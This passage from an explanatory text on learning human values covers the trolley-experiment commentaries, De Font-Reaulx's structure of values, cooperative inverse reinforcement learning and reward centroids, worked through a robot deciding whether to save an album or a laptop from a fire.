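The paper drew four published commentaries. Evans and Brandt pointed out that an association in one group and no clear association in the other do not prove that the groups differ, and the direct test found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets accepted this in their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), and added that their experiment was far too small for that test, with less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They still maintained that imaginary dilemmas are of little use for predicting behaviour, and called for larger studies by other laboratories.

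In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford noted that they had already compared hypothetical and real-life choices. Bostyn and Roets replied that the earlier experiments took away benefits the researchers had introduced, such as donated meals, and did not place a victim in front of the participant. Another study that Bostyn and colleagues cite found that people were more willing to hurt others for money in reality than they said they would be. These results give an observer reason to be wary of using interviews to predict what people would do in a rescue, but they don't show how to correct such predictions.

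They also leave open which answer better reflects a person's values. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge an unfamiliar situation when they imagine it, or give an answer that makes them look good. Either would be a reason to trust the imagined answer less. But the students at the cages had 20 seconds to decide, and although the researchers asked how much they doubted their decision, they didn't ask whether the students would stand by it a month later.

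### Inferring one value from another

An observer who has seen a resident respond to only one fire might learn more by considering the resident's other values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from the fact that people care about far more than their behaviour shows. He would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would hate it too, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values, such as health.

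De Font-Reaulx argues that many values have this structure. Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. Someone who sees her at the clinic can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and from this that she wants to avoid the flu. Conversely, someone who knows that she wants to avoid the flu and believes that the vaccine helps can predict, before she acts, that she will want it.

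He calculates the value $V(o)$ of an outcome $o$ by adding its value for its own sake, $r(o)$, to the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

For an outcome $x$ that either happens or does not, the simple version of the impact comes to

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \bigl[V(x) - V(\text{not } x)\bigr]\,\bigl[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \text{not } o)\bigr],$$

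where the probabilities are the person's own beliefs.

Suppose the resident values the album only because they want to look at the family photographs in old age, which is worth 10 to them. They put the chance of doing so at 0.9 if the album survives and 0.1 if it burns, since a cousin might have copies. The album is then worth $10 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 8$. The laptop matters because it holds a half-finished book, which is worth 6 to the resident if they finish it. They put the chance of finishing it at 0.95 with the laptop and 0.45 without, so the laptop is worth $6 \times (0.95 - 0.45) = 3$.

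If the resident scans the photographs, the chance of seeing them in old age without the album might rise to 0.85, and the album's value would fall to 0.5. An observer who knew why the resident wanted the album could predict, without having seen a fire, that the resident should now take the laptop. Evidence about the resident's reasons is also plentiful in ordinary life. The observer might notice that the resident often looks through old photographs, or hear the resident worry about the book.

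The probabilities in the formula must describe only what the album's survival would cause. Its survival is also evidence that the fire was small, and after a small fire the resident is more likely to still have a home. But saving the album does not save the home, so the home should not add to the album's value. De Font-Reaulx avoids this mistake by using a standard tool from causal inference that treats $o$ as imposed from outside.

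De Font-Reaulx criticises IRL for hiding these connections. From Miriam's visit to the clinic, an IRL method might infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself, and learn nothing about her attitude to the flu. This is a fair complaint about methods that assign reward directly to the visit. But a Markov decision process that included catching the flu as a later state could represent her real motive, and he accepts that reinforcement learning already has most of the necessary tools.

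Even with the right states, behaviour may not show which outcome Miriam wants for its own sake, just as it was hard to tell the resident who wanted to be in the study from the one who wanted to get the laptop out. We believe that Miriam wants to avoid the flu because we already know that people dislike being ill and rarely enjoy injections. This kind of inference therefore relies on knowledge of human nature as well as behaviour, and is only as good as that knowledge. The knowledge is fairly reliable for scorpions and flu, but much less so for photo albums, which some people treasure and others keep out of guilt. De Font-Reaulx offers a philosophical argument and a formula, but has not tested them on people's actual choices.

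He also asks, without answering, whether a helpful machine should serve a desire based on a false belief or the desire the person would have if they knew the facts. For example, a person may enjoy smoking because they falsely believe that it is harmless. The regretful resident may also have acted on a false belief. If the laptop had copied the book to a server every night, the chance of finishing the book without it was perhaps 0.94 rather than 0.45, and the laptop was worth 0.06. An observer who knew the resident's reasons could correct the mistaken belief, recalculate, and reach the same conclusion that the resident reached through regret.

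### A game in which the person teaches

So far the observer has only watched. A robot that lives with the resident can also ask questions, and the resident can deliberately show it things. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game with two players, a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward in every round,

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

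which depends on the state, the person's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$ and a set of numbers $\theta$ describing what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible $\theta$ and has to learn the rest from the person.

Sharing the reward keeps the robot from adopting the person's desires as its own. A robot that watches someone in the morning may learn that they want coffee, but it should not then try to get coffee for itself. In this game the robot's aim is always to increase the person's reward, and learning $\theta$ helps it to do so. The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the rules do not mention teaching or learning.

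People can sometimes teach best by acting slightly against their own wishes. In an example from the paper, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are then worth 1.02, slightly more than one of each, which is worth 1.

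A person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that the person likes staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own two items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. In general, making only staples is worth $92(1-\theta)$ in total and making one of each is worth 51, so the person should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, while a person who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

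Ordinary IRL assumes that the person is ignoring the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how much this limits the robot's learning by simulating a person who steered a robot around a grid, after which the robot had to act alone. A person who ignored the robot's need to learn went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other squares. A person who was teaching visited the other good squares too. Over 500 randomly chosen values of $\theta$, the robot did significantly better after being taught, although it used an ordinary maximum entropy method in both cases.

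The robot also learned best when it expected moderately random behaviour. It learned nothing if it expected purely random behaviour, and if it expected perfect behaviour, many values of $\theta$ led to the same path, so the person could not signal which one was true.

The theory gives the best pair of policies for two players who can coordinate perfectly before the game begins. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games that also works without assuming the person is rational. But without that assumption, the robot needs another model of how the person behaves.

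A mistake about whether the person is teaching could be serious. A resident might carry the album out during a fire drill to show the robot what to save. In a real fire, the resident is trying to get out and doesn't mean taking the laptop as a lesson. A robot that had learned to look for lessons might treat it as one and remember it for years.

### How much an answer is worth

Suppose the resident has saved the album once, in a fire where both objects were equally easy to reach. The robot now assigns a probability of 0.73 to the album being worth 2 and the laptop 1, and 0.27 to the reverse. Another fire breaks out, and the robot has time to fetch one object. As in the earlier Bayesian example, the expected values are 1.73 for the album and 1.27 for the laptop.

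If the robot asks first and gets a truthful answer, it will always fetch the object worth 2. Asking is therefore worth up to $2 - 1.73 = 0.27$. This number is also the probability that the robot would otherwise fetch the wrong object, because the wrong object is worth 1 less.

Asking helps only if the answer is reliable enough. If the answer matches what the resident really values with probability $q$, a robot that follows it expects $1 + q$, so asking is worth $q - 0.73$. When the answer is right 90 per cent of the time, asking is worth 0.17. When it is right 73 per cent of the time or less, asking is worth nothing, because the robot would do at least as well by fetching the album whatever the resident said. Someone shouting through smoke may not answer reliably enough for asking to help.

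Asking also takes time. Suppose the fire has a fixed chance $h$ of ending the rescue attempt in each minute, both objects take equally long to fetch, and an attempt that ends saves nothing. Waiting $t$ minutes for a truthful answer is worthwhile if

$$2(1-h)^t > 1.73.$$

| Chance per minute that the attempt ends | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 14 minutes |
| 0.1 | About 80 seconds |
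| 0.3 | About 24 seconds |

These limits leave out any danger to the resident. If the resident has to stop on the stairs to answer, the robot should not ask.

The robot's willingness to ask also depends on its estimate of its own uncertainty. If it had assumed an inverse temperature of 5 instead of 1, the same rescue would have led it to assign a 99 per cent probability to the album being worth more. It would then value an answer at only 0.01 and, in the middle row of the table, would wait about three seconds. If the resident in fact chose almost at random in the first fire, the robot would badly need to ask but would have little incentive to do so. A wrong behavioural model can therefore remove most of the reason that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning gives a robot to ask questions.

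When there is no time for an answer, the robot has to act on what it believes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a robot will learn nothing more, it does best by acting as though the average reward were the true one. Here that means fetching the album.

The average can favour the less likely explanation if the stakes are unequal. Suppose the laptop is worth 5 instead of 2 under that explanation. Its average value becomes $0.73 \times 1 + 0.27 \times 5 = 2.08$, and the robot should fetch it even though the resident probably prefers the album. This is sensible if the laptop might hold the only copy of a life's work. But if the 5 is large only because the robot used a different scale for that explanation, the robot will fetch the wrong object.

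A household robot could avoid much of this by asking the resident before there is a fire, when a question takes a few seconds and puts nobody in danger. The experiment with the mice suggests that an answer about an imagined fire might be a poor guide to what the resident would do in a real one. But the robot needs to know what to fetch, not what the resident would grab, so a considered answer given in advance may be the better guide.

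### Acting on the centre of the possible rewards

In these calculations the robot had a probability for each reward function, but an observer often has only a set of reward functions that fit the behaviour and no good grounds for favouring any of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose planning with the *centroid* of the set, the average of all the reward functions in it. A plan's expected total under the average reward equals the average of its expected totals under each separate reward, so the best plan for the centroid is the one that loses least on average.

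The set has no limits, since rewards can be as large as one likes, so the observer has to cut it off somewhere before averaging. An obvious way, treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, introduces a bias. If each action in the house with a front door downstairs and two windows upstairs gets a random reward, going upstairs will be best more than half the time, because it offers the better of two windows, and the better of two random numbers tends to be higher than a single one. Before seeing anyone move, the observer would already be assuming that people prefer to go upstairs. Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by limiting the values that the rewards lead to, instead of the rewards themselves.

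They then work out the centroid exactly. If the person acts optimally and never randomises, then in every state the person visited, it is equivalent to

$$\bar r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the person takes action } a \text{ in } s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For maximum causal entropy policies, it is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. The first reward appeared earlier in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, under which the resident wanted every step for its own sake, and the second appeared as the starting reward in the classification method. A robot that averages over everything the resident might have wanted is left with an instruction to do what the resident did.

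This is good advice in the original house, where Lazzati and Metelli prove that, if the behavioural model is correct, the best policy for the centroid is also best for the true reward. It can fail badly when the house changes. Suppose the resident who leaves through the study stays outside afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10. Going straight outside earns 0 for the first step and 1 for each step after it, for a total of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Going through the study earns 1 at every step, so it is worth 10.

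If a beam blocked the study's outer door, the robot would go into the study and push at the door until the roof collapsed. The centroid rewards the robot for trying the door, whether or not it gets through, so going in and pushing forever is still worth 10.

Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show a milder form of the same tendency. They reversed the controls in a grid of 100 squares, so that the command for left moved the agent right, and planned with the centroid. In the squares the demonstrator had visited, the agent tried to repeat the demonstrator's commands. The resident would want this only if they cared more about the commands than about where they ended up. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier researchers had found errors when applying $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ to new environments. They present their method as a reasonable choice for someone with no other information. So far, it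 works only for problems small enough to list every state.

The centroid also depends on knowing how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that if the planner could be anything, every reward function fits the observed behaviour. That set includes the exact opposite of each reward function, so with equal weights they cancel. The average is then zero everywhere, and the robot has no reason to prefer one action to another.

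A more cautious robot could make the choice whose largest possible loss is smallest, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) recommend in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Suppose the robot knows that either the album is worth 2 and the laptop 1, or the reverse, but not how likely each case is. Fetching either object risks a loss of 1. Tossing a fair coin to decide which to fetch loses 0.5 on average in both cases, and no other choice has a lower maximum average loss.

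If the robot has to report a single reward function, the cautious answer is to value both objects at 1.5, halfway between the two possibilities. Lazzati and Metelli point out that such an answer may not be among the rewards that fit. Here it describes a resident who is indifferent between the objects, but under both possibilities the resident prefers one of them.

The maximum loss also shows whether the robot has enough information to act. If the resident will accept an expected loss of at most 0.2, the robot cannot guarantee staying within that limit in this example. Lazzati and Metelli say that it should then collect more information or settle for a weaker guarantee. In a fire, it may have no time to collect more information, and waiting until both objects burn would lose 2, four times as much as tossing the coin.
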